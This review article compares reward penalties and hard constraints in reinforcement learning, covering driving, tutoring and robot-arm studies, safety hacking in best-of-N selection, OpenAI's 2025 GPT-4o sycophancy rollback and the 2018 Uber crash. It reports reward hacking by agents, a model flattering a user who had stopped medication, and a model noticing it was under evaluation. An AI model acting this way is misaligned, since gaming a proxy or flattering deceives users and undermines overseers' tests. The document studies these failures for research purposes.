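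Agents can also exploit a proxy in much simpler settings. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent rewarded for what a cheap sensor reported, rather than for actual cleaning, found two ways to exploit the difference. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training but no longer does once the model's answers become unusual.

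### A planner that hardly reacts to its weights

Some results suggest that the exact weights matter little. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, built a driving planner that scores possible paths for distance to other vehicles, progress and comfort. They varied all three weights and found only a minor effect on the planner's nuPlan score. Removing a term lowered the score noticeably, and removing progress lowered it most.

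Unlike a trained policy, the planner can choose only from 128 four-second paths proposed by a rule-based program, all of which stay on the road, go in the right direction and obey the speed limit. Ten times a second, the planner reweights these paths based on what other drivers might do and follows the best one. Changing a weight therefore matters only if it changes which path ranks first. Even if the designer sets the weights badly, the car can do no worse than follow the worst proposed path.

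A policy trained for hundreds of millions of steps has no such list, so it can combine small actions into behaviour that nobody proposed, such as slowing down so that a traffic light is red when it arrives. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. A result about weights in the planner therefore doesn't carry over to a policy like CaRL.

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested a limited range of weights, never weighting comfort more than progress. The score they watched is not very sensitive to comfort. Comfort makes up 2 parts in 16 of the weighted average, so an 8-point change in comfort moves that average by only 1 point.

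Their detailed results show that a higher overall score can hide a loss of comfort. In 30 lane-changing scenes with realistic simulated traffic, they compared the planner with an earlier one that chooses from the same kind of proposals but ignores how other drivers will react. The overall score rose from 63 to 70, but the comfort score fell from 93 to 73, which means the new planner met the comfort standard in 22 scenes and the earlier one in 28.

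### Comfort at the passenger's request

A designer can let passengers choose the weighting instead of fixing one for everybody. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a passenger asks the car aloud to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. A language model interprets the request and prompts the passenger to confirm it, and the car then switches between two separately trained policies, one fast and one comfortable. Both obey the stop command. The fast policy's reward omits the comfort policy's penalty on jerk and gives twice as much weight to speed and to keeping a typical gap to the car in front.

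The researchers ran each policy 25 times in a traffic simulator, with different amounts of traffic.

| Average over 25 runs | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (metres per second) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Gap to the car in front (seconds) | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Time to collision (seconds) | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

The comfort policy was only about 2.5% slower, and its speed varied less. Its average jerk was 0.2 metres per second cubed, but the tables include no jerk figure for the fast policy, so it is hard to tell how much effect the jerk penalty had. The comfort policy's larger gap is probably a by-product of the weights. The gap reward peaks at about 1.3 seconds in both modes, so the comfort policy kept a gap well above the one with the highest reward, most likely because it lost less reward by doing so.

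No passengers rode in or rated these cars. The researchers measured the driving in simulation, tested the language model on 33 written requests, and assessed its explanations themselves. The model interpreted 32 requests correctly but treated one request to stop as a request to drive more carefully. Passengers can pick a mode, but the designers decided what comfort means. A passenger who chose comfort because of motion sickness might be happy, while one who was late might be annoyed by a gap of more than six seconds that lets other cars cut in.

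One exploit did show up in simulation during development. An early reward penalised cars that failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or a pedestrian crossing. Some versions stopped much too early. When the researchers shortened the distance, the car learned to break the rule without being penalised. They replaced the penalty with an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, so that stopping became an ordinary case of following the vehicle ahead.

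### Comfort thresholds without passengers

Simulators expose such exploits well because researchers can define both the proxy and the true reward and compute both for every run. When Pan and colleagues found that larger networks held a car on the ramp, they could confirm that average speed had risen and commutes had become slower. But the finding is only as good as the true reward written into the program, and for comfort that reward is usually another set of thresholds.

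Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge this. They call comfort a subjective human feeling and say its thresholds should come from human data, which don't exist for CARLA's simulated cars. They therefore chose limits that a car could easily meet. In nuPlan they used the benchmark's limits, which come from recorded human driving.

| Limit before the comfort penalty applies | CARLA | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
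| Braking (metres per second squared) | 20 | 4.05 |
| Sideways acceleration (metres per second squared) | 9 | 4.89 |
| Jerk (metres per second cubed) | 30 | 8.37 |

Recorded driving is a better basis for comfort limits than a guess, but it shows only how people drove and not how their passengers felt. Meeting the limits also doesn't guarantee a good ride. In nuPlan, one older learned planner scored 98.8 for comfort, almost the same as replayed human driving, but only 69 for avoiding collisions.

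In CARLA, a car can brake at about twice the acceleration of gravity before the comfort penalty applies. A policy trained there could brake far harder than any passenger would accept and still have a perfect comfort factor, and the driving score wouldn't reflect the harsh braking.

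## Experiments comparing penalties with constraints

An agent trained with a penalty can break a comfort or safety limit whenever the gain is large enough. A constraint is meant to prevent this, but in training it usually works as a penalty whose weight the algorithm chooses. A fair experiment would therefore measure violations the same way for both designs and try penalty weights at least as large as the one the constrained algorithm converges to, but published comparisons rarely do this.

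### A tutor rewarded for engagement

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained a simulated tutor that picks the next topic for a student. The tutor's reward measures only engagement. Three costs account for learning: one for practice without measurable progress, one for undemanding activities such as hints and encouragement, and one for engagement without learning. The researchers set a budget for each cost relative to what an unconstrained tutor incurs. A prerequisite rule also restricts the tutor's choices directly. In the larger tests, the tutor can't pick a topic until the student's estimated mastery of each of its prerequisites reaches 0.7.

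In the smallest test, the tutor makes a single choice between an empty but engaging activity, which earns 1 and breaks the limit, and real teaching, which earns 0.6 and doesn't. The constrained tutor learned to teach and earned 0.6. A tutor that trained without the constraint, and had its forbidden action blocked only afterwards, earned almost nothing because it had never learned to teach. Any penalty above 0.4 would also make teaching the better choice in this test, but the results tables leave out the penalised tutor.

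The main comparison uses 15 topics and ten training runs per method. The penalised tutor's reward is engagement minus 0.5 times the first cost and minus the third cost. It omits the cost of undemanding activities.

| Discounted total | Unconstrained | Penalised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 34.64 | 34.64 | 32.73 |
| Practice without progress | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.871 |
| Undemanding activities | 19.02 | 19.02 | 9.69 |
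| Engagement without learning | 27.14 | 27.14 | 23.14 |

The penalty appears to have had no effect, and Olukola and Rahimi conclude that penalties of this kind can't solve the problem. Their figures suggest instead that the penalised reward did favour the better behaviour but training failed to find it. Compared with the penalised tutor, the constrained tutor gives up 1.9 of engagement and avoids 4.0 of penalties, so it scores about 2.1 higher on the reward that the penalised tutor was trained to maximise.

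Olukola and Rahimi report that they checked that the penalty was active, and describe it as small relative to engagement. But by the published formula, the penalty totals about 27.6, compared with 34.6 for engagement. The penalised and unconstrained results also match in every published digit, including the standard deviations between runs. Even a slight change in the rewards normally makes training runs diverge from one another, so it is worth checking whether the penalty reached the learning algorithm.

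They also varied the size of the shaping term from 0.05 to 5, in a version with 25 topics, and got the unconstrained result every time. But they describe that term as a bonus for gains in mastery, not a penalty on the costs, and mastery rises so little at each step that the bonus is negligible. The finding that size doesn't matter therefore applies to that bonus and doesn't show what a larger penalty on the costs would do.

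The multipliers suggest that the size of the weights could matter a great deal. In two further environments, the constraint algorithm raised its weight on undemanding activities to between 6 and 8, and its weight on engagement without learning to between 5 and 9. The fixed penalty weighted these costs at 0 and 1, respectively. Training a tutor on a fixed penalty with the larger weights would show whether the constraint contributes anything besides larger weights.

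The methods also differ in that only the constrained tutor trained with the prerequisite rule. According to the paper, the budgets in the simulation were 1.02 times the unconstrained tutor's costs. An unconstrained tutor already meets such a budget, so the multipliers would not have needed to rise. The prerequisite rule may therefore explain much of the improvement.

Olukola and Rahimi built the two further environments from the records of Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, and of a Chinese mathematics platform. Simulated students gained 18% more mastery per session with the constrained tutor on the Junyi data and 54% more on the Chinese data. But the constraint mostly failed to keep costs within budget. No run met all three budgets on the Junyi data and only a fifth did on the Chinese data, even though a cost 1% below the unconstrained tutor's was enough to meet a budget. On the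 Junyi data, the cost of practice without progress rose from 0.674 to 0.707. The 54% gain needs checking, because the unconstrained results for the Chinese platform match those for the 15-topic simulation digit for digit, although the Chinese environment has 14 topics and a different prerequisite structure.

### A robot arm with a collision budget

*SafeDojo* (2026) includes a closer comparison, which keeps the measure of cost the same and changes only how the weight behaves. A robot arm has to move objects past obstacles. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It practises inside a second network that generates video of what the camera would see, so its mistakes there don't damage anything. One classifier estimates from the generated frames whether the task has succeeded, and another estimates the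 chance that the arm touches an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, and the budget is 0.2.

The policy makes 16 attempts at the same task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The score scales reward r and cost c separately before combining them:

score = (r − mean of r) / SD of r − η × (c − mean of c) / SD of c

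SD is the standard deviation within the group and η is the Lagrange multiplier. A plain penalty would compute r − λc first and scale the result afterwards. Up to a common factor, separate scaling gives the same score as a penalty with

λ = η × (SD of r) / (SD of c)

so the effective penalty changes from group to group. Suppose the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the costs one of 0.03. With η = 0.5, separate scaling is equivalent to a penalty weight of 5. A fixed λ of 0.5 would give cost a twentieth of the influence of reward, and the policy might never learn to avoid obstacles.

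Separate scaling has drawbacks too. If all 16 attempts are safe, small differences in their cost count as much as the difference between a safe attempt and a dangerous one in another group. The multiplier also no longer equals the reward deducted per unit of cost, so a designer can't use it to judge whether the budget is too strict.

After each round, η changes by 0.05 times the amount by which the average cost exceeds 0.2. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so η can rise by at most 0.04 or fall by at most 0.01 per round. Training lasts only 20 to 100 rounds, which leaves η little time to correct a bad starting value. On one task, the starting value made a large difference:

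| Starting η | Task completed | Completed without contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

The researchers chose 0.2. They still had to tune a weight, even though a constraint is meant to make that unnecessary.

When η was held at its starting value of 0.3 instead of adapting, the arm completed the task more often (68% of the time instead of 60%) but completed it without contact slightly less often (46% instead of 48%). About a third of its successes involved hitting something, compared with a fifth when η could adapt. The two-point difference in safe completions, on a single task, is too small to favour either method. Both did better than a version with no safety signal, which reached 38%.

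Across 16 simulated tasks, *SafeDojo* reports safe completion rates of 53% for its method and 45% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. When obstacles were in positions not used in training, both rates were about 50%. On physical robots, with ten trials of each of five tasks, the rates were 70% for *SafeDojo*'s method and 36% for SafeVLA. None of these larger tests includes a fixed penalty. The chosen policy's average cost of 0.101 was within its budget, but this is the cost the classifier predicted in generated video. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the robot meets the limit in use.

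### Limits on the actions themselves

A limit on average cost still allows an occasional very bad moment. A designer who wants every moment to be acceptable can instead remove unacceptable actions from the agent's choices. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with simulated cars learning to drive in recorded traffic scenes.

Ten times a second, the car picks one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. Before each choice, the software uses the car's speed, steering angle and last acceleration to calculate which commands would keep lengthwise and sideways acceleration and jerk within limits. It then spreads the 91 choices evenly across that range, and the middle choice usually repeats the last command.

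A simpler method would keep the original 91 commands and cut each one back to the nearest permitted value, but the car would lose fine control at high speed. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast can turn its wheels only about a quarter as far within the same limit. Most of the original steering commands would then shrink to the same permitted extreme.

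The limits come from earlier work by Bae and colleagues on passengers' preferences. The "normal" profile uses thresholds for seated passengers, and the "aggressive" profile uses the extremes of observed human driving. The results below are averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 scenes not used in training.

| Limits | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
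| Aggressive | 96.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Normal | 92.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Cars with enforced limits almost never exceeded them, and then by at most 0.26%. Without enforcement, cars broke the aggressive limits on well over a quarter of their steps and at worst reached about 46 times the permitted jerk.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that enforcing the limits only slightly reduces performance. Under the aggressive profile, the share of cars reaching their goals fell by less than two points, but collisions more than tripled. Some of that increase is probably an artefact, because the unlimited cars avoided crashes with manoeuvres that no real car could make. Comparing the aggressive and normal limits is a better guide to the effect of prioritising comfort, because people drive within both. Tightening the limits from aggressive to normal raised the collision rate from 1.65% to 2.27%, an increase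 of more than a third.

Moving from aggressive to normal limits also slowed the cars down. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds, and a car leaves it on reaching its goal, colliding or leaving the road. The share of cars that ran out of time before doing any of these rose from under 1% to nearly 4%, which accounts for about three quarters of the drop in cars reaching their goal.

The paper doesn't compare these cars with a penalised one. It argues against penalties in principle, because a car with a penalty for jerk will still brake violently whenever doing so gains more than the penalty subtracts. Passengers may want that in an emergency, since even someone who dislikes hard braking would prefer it to hitting a lorry. A direct penalty with sensible weights expresses this preference, whereas a hard limit prevents the car from braking any harder, even to avoid a crash.

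Rothenhäusler and colleagues accept that comfort limits restrict a car's ability to react to danger, but reply that the designer can pick a looser profile and that the aggressive one already allows everything a human driver would do. The second point holds only if the driving data behind that profile include real emergencies, which are rare. A car could also switch to looser limits when it predicts a crash, but they didn't test this. The designer would have to prevent the car from learning to get into situations where it predicts a crash so that it can drive faster.

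Under the aggressive profile, the cars spent about 74% of their steps in the acceleration band beyond the normal limits. This is roughly what theory predicts, since a limit gives the cars no reason to drive more gently than it requires. The reward covered collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, but not comfort. The paper suggests using reward to choose a driving style within the limits. The constraint would then exclude the worst rides, and a comfort term in the reward would improve the permitted ones.

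### Safety and the task in separate networks

Hard limits don't specify what the car should do when every available action breaks them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) address this case in *FAITH*. They also object to both penalties and multipliers, arguing that each requires a single policy to learn from two signals, one for the task and one for safety. When these signals favor different actions, each training update can undo part of the last. A small penalty permits violations, a large one makes the policy overly cautious, and an adaptive multiplier can make training unstable.

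Their method splits the work between two networks. The first proposes an action and learns only from the task reward. The second, a safety filter, changes the action before the robot carries it out. To train the filter, a further network estimates Q(s, a), the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as it can. A value of zero or less means that the robot can stay safe. The filter learns to choose the action a that minimises

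(size of the change from the proposed action)² + λ × max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where δ is a small safety margin. If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it alone. If no action is safe, the second term still favours the least harmful one. For an ideal filter, the predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between any two actions.

The second term is itself a fixed penalty, and the method's safety depends on its weight. In a simple test, the robot is a point that must stay within 1 unit of the centre of a line but is rewarded for moving towards a spot 2 units away. The method was safe every time from starting positions where safety was possible. With λ at half its usual maximum it was safe 99.99% of the time, and with a quarter it was almost never safe. The method still has to trade safety against the task, but it does so when correcting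 single actions instead of when training the task policy, which makes the trade-off easier to resolve.

The filter's advantage is in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that a task policy with a perfect filter can achieve exactly the best return available in the constrained problem, but a multiplier method that worked perfectly would achieve the same return.

On the line test, the filtered policy had the highest return of all the methods that stayed safe. Penalised policies traded safety against return as the penalty weight changed, and a multiplier method's results varied widely between its three training runs. From starting positions where a violation was unavoidable, a penalty with a weight of 100 kept harm as low as the filter did. In a second test, in which a simulated car drives in circles between boundaries, only the filtered policy avoided every violation. When the filter was added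 only after training, the task policy's return in the car test fell from 19.2 to 9.0, because it hadn't learned to work around the filter's corrections.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk without entering a space representing a person. It stayed out in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered robot, which stayed out in 80%. They left penalty and multiplier methods out of this test because of poor performance and gave no figures for them. The evidence that separation beats a penalty therefore comes from the two small tests.

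In a harder version, somebody shoves the robot at the start. The filtered robot stayed out of the protected space in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best alternative, but its return was about 30% lower. After a strong shove, it stopped trying to balance and fell away from the person. This ranking of harms is sensible, but it results from the designers' decision to count only entering the space as unsafe. They would have to define harm differently for a robot carrying hot soup.

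### Passing the check while breaking the limit

All of these constraints apply to a measured cost, and an agent can exploit a mistake in that measurement just as it can exploit a mistake in a reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this problem in a common setup for language models, where the system generates N answers to a question, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. *Safety hacking* occurs when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

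The road with the swells illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a planner draws N routes at random, discards any with recorded jolts, and takes the one with the highest arrival value. One route in a hundred uses the swells, which the accelerometer doesn't register. The rough road fails the check. The smooth road passes and is worth 8.1, and the road with the swells passes and is worth 9, so the planner takes the swells whenever they appear among the N routes. The probability of this is

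1 − 0.99ᴺ

or 1% for one route, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. The check makes the same rare mistake throughout. Searching harder makes the planner more likely to find the mistake and prefer it.

Wachi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If unsafe answers dominate among those that pass the check and get very high reward scores, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows, even if the safety model's average error is arbitrarily small. A designer therefore can't judge a constraint by the accuracy of its check alone.

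In their simulation, 39% of answers are safe and pass the check, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the check rejects the rest. The reward model's errors are five times as large for the unsafe answers that pass as for the safe ones. About 2% of the returned answers are unsafe with N = 1, and 99.96% are with N = 8,192. When the errors are equally large for both groups, safety hacking vanishes by N = 32, because the safe answers really are better and larger samples make them more likely to be selected.

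The effect was much milder in real language models. The researchers generated 256 answers to each of 714 test questions that invite harmful replies, and used a separate classifier to label answers as safe or unsafe. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. It became rarer for every answer that passed to be unsafe, so the increase came from unsafe answers that outscored safe ones. With a different reward model but the same answers and safety check, the share fell to 6.8%. The classifier is also a proxy, so all these rates depend on how it labels answers.

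Their remedy resembles the one that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for rewards. Instead of always returning the top answer, the system chooses at random among those that pass, giving higher-scoring answers more weight but limiting how far the result can depart from an unweighted choice. If a share κ of the passing answers is unsafe, then

probability of an unsafe answer ≤ κ + √(χ² × κ(1 − κ))

where χ² again measures the departure. The limit doesn't grow with N. In the simulation κ is 2.5% and χ² is at most 4, so the guarantee is about 34%. The actual rate stayed below 2.5% for every N.

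The remedy stops the search from amplifying the check's mistakes, but it can't correct them. It can also do worse than ordinary selection, which returns the top answer. With the better reward model at N = 256, 8.7% of answers were unsafe under the remedy and 6.8% under ordinary selection, because answers with high reward scores were more likely to be safe here.

### A fixed penalty against an adaptive multiplier

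If a constraint and a penalty use the same flawed measure, the choice between them depends on how well each one trains. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue for a fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They compare their chatbot with one trained using Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm and adjusts a multiplier during training. They object that the multiplier guarantees the limit only on average over training.

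Their objective uses an exact penalty, equal to λ times the amount by which expected harm exceeds the limit. They prove that expected harm at the optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. They assume in the proof that the expected reward is never negative, but the theorem allows rewards as low as −R_max, in which case λ has to be twice as large. In practice they chose λ by trying several values, so the fixed penalty needs tuning too.

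People compared the two chatbots' answers to 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the chatbots into harmful replies. They judged the fixed-penalty chatbot's answer less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, with 40 ties. They judged its answer more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503.

Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the Safe-RLHF model that measures harm, which reacts to alarming words and rejects many harmless answers. The new model was trained on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Either change could have produced the better chatbot, and the researchers leave separating the two effects to future work. The new model also makes mistakes that a search could exploit. Of 898 answers from their chatbot that it rated safe, people judged 56 unsafe.

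One of the smaller experiments varies only the penalty weight, λ. When λ adapted between 3 and 10, many replies to the trick prompts still broke the limit. When λ was fixed at 30, every reply met the limit according to the new measure, but the chatbot became much less helpful because the heavy penalty suppressed borderline answers that were safe and useful. The fixed weight was always at least three times the adaptive one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty's size from the effect of adapting it. If expected harm was still over the limit when the adaptive weight stopped at 10, either the weight was capped or training ended too soon. Fixing λ at 10 would help to show which difference mattered.

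## Deployed systems that reward or limit a human priority

Researchers ran most of the experiments with penalties and constraints in simulators, where they can change one setting and run everything again. A report on a deployed system can establish that the same mechanisms occur outside a simulator, but not how often. It rarely settles whether another design would have done better, because nobody can repeat the incident with that design. In two well-documented cases, OpenAI rewarded a chatbot partly for its users' approval, and Uber limited how hard a test car could brake.

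### A reward for users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have answered honestly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

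OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which made user approval a direct part of the reward.

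User feedback is often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies.

Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

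| Reply | Approval has 20% of the weight | Approval has 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once approval has more than a third of the weight. If two changes each move 20% of the weight to approval, neither alone makes the flattering reply score higher, but together they do. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model, and it reports that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

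Giving approval as a potential would have avoided the problem, but only by removing its influence on which replies are best.

### Tests that measured the same thing

The update did well on most of OpenAI's tests, including its automated tests of behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but a flattered user may have no bad intentions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

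OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the new model, tried by a small number of users, with the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. Such tests track measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more approval could therefore do well in the test without being more helpful, because the test relied partly on the same proxy as the training. In simulators, researchers can avoid this problem by scoring agents on a true reward that was not used in training, but OpenAI had no such score for sycophancy.

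Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive test results over their impressions and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

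### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's account supports the claim that rewarding approval can produce flattery in a product used by the public. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal caused this episode. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. It doesn't report a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, which would separate these causes.

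Georgetown Law offers some outside support for the mechanism. It cites research in which convincingly written sycophantic answers beat correct ones a non-negligible fraction of the time. It also notes that AI companies have an incentive to build products that people enjoy using, which could lead commercial decisions, as well as the reward, to favour flattery.

The episode doesn't give a failure rate either. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and withdrew this one, but milder sycophancy in the other versions might not have caused enough complaints to be noticed.

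### From a reward to a condition for release

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead, and to let users adjust the chatbot's behaviour more. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, since somebody who likes being told to quit a job may feel differently a month later. But it is also harder to learn from, because the user may have received hundreds of replies by then, any of which could have affected the rating.

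In the fuller account, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and proposed an extra trial phase with volunteers. These measures work like a constraint on the finished model, because high approval can't make up for a failed test the way it could when both were terms in a weighted reward.

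A release test can still miss behaviour it doesn't measure. If a company trains many candidates and releases the most popular one that passes, it is searching among models much as the system studied by Wachi and colleagues searched among answers. That search favours any flattery that users like and the test misses. OpenAI's commitment to give more weight to testers' impressions offers some protection, because testers can object to behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

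### Measuring sycophancy since then

OpenAI's later figures suggest that sycophancy fell. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article published by PCWPlus in October 2026, reports that in OpenAI's targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% for its successor, GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying subscribers. These percentages don't show which training change caused the drop, and the article doesn't say which version of GPT-4o OpenAI used for comparison.

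By late 2026, OpenAI was also testing for related harms that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users talk with the model about mental health, self-harm or their emotional reliance on the chatbot. The simulated users respond to what the model writes, so the conversation can develop in ways that a fixed list of prompts wouldn't allow. OpenAI checks every reply against its policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so the error rates don't estimate how often ordinary users receive a bad reply.

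The system card also describes a safer use of user feedback. OpenAI collects conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors and checks whether a new model makes the same mistakes. The complaints are used to choose test cases, but the model is scored on factual accuracy, so it can't improve its score by being more agreeable. This works less well for emotional support, where there may be no agreed fact to check.

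HealthBench Professional, another test in the card, has a correction for a known exploit. Graders award points for answers to medical questions, and longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. This correction is simple because length is easy to count, whereas correcting an approval rating for flattery would require a reliable measure of flattery.

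OpenAI trains the model to apply the Model Spec using many varied examples. It also trains the model to work through particular difficulties, such as how to respond to signs of a mental health problem. This training guides the model towards good behaviour regardless of whether a user liked the reply.

Better test results are harder to interpret when the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Those tests didn't measure sycophancy, but a test that did would have the same problem if the model recognised it.

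Chatbots in general still give way under pressure. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London of 15 AI models that had answered questions about climate correctly. When researchers disputed the answers, all 15 models abandoned a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, using three false claims and three kinds of pressure, and one of the three chatbots gave way. Neither test shows that rewarding approval causes this behavior. A model that has learned to accept valid corrections might also accept mistaken ones.

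### A test car with capped braking

The Uber case involved a limit that engineers had written into the driving software, not a reward it had learned to maximise. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

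| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 | 44 | The software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
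| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) and jerk to 5 metres per second cubed. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

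If the collision had become avoidable within the caps, for example because the other person had moved, the car then braked as hard as the caps allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually. It would not brake at the maximum just to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because its software, which was still under development, sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist and could have made unnecessary extreme manoeuvres in response. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, gives the same reason and describes the operator as the primary countermeasure in an emergency. Rothenhäusler and colleagues capped the same two quantities for passengers' comfort, but that was not Uber's stated reason for the delay.

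### How much the caps and the delay mattered

The speeds in the table allow a rough estimate of how much harder braking would have slowed the car. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and only 1.2 seconds remained. At the permitted jerk, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its cap of 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked as hard as both caps allowed from that moment, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. If the jerk cap had been 20, the figure Uber adopted after the crash, and the braking cap had stayed the same, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

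The low jerk cap therefore limited how much the car could have gained by braking at once instead of waiting out the delay. The cap mattered so much because the software recognised the danger late, which left little time for braking to build up. The rule against braking only to reduce an impact probably made little difference in this crash. Only 0.2 seconds remained when the delay ended, and braking within the original caps for that long would have slowed the car by about a fifth of a mile per hour.

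That rule could matter a great deal in another crash, because it in effect counts every collision the same, whatever the speed. Once the software predicts an unavoidable collision, the rule does not reward hard braking. A direct penalty that increased with impact speed would favor a slower collision. When no action is safe, Zhang and colleagues' safety filter selects the least harmful one.

The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back an action may be reasonable in a system that still makes errors. It objected to combining that pause with a decision not to brake hard when braking could only lessen an impact, because together they removed layers of protection. It concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

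### Other causes of the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a personal cell phone. The operator looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had not monitored its operators enough or done enough to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The software also gave no warning when the one-second delay began, although the operator was supposed to intervene during that second.

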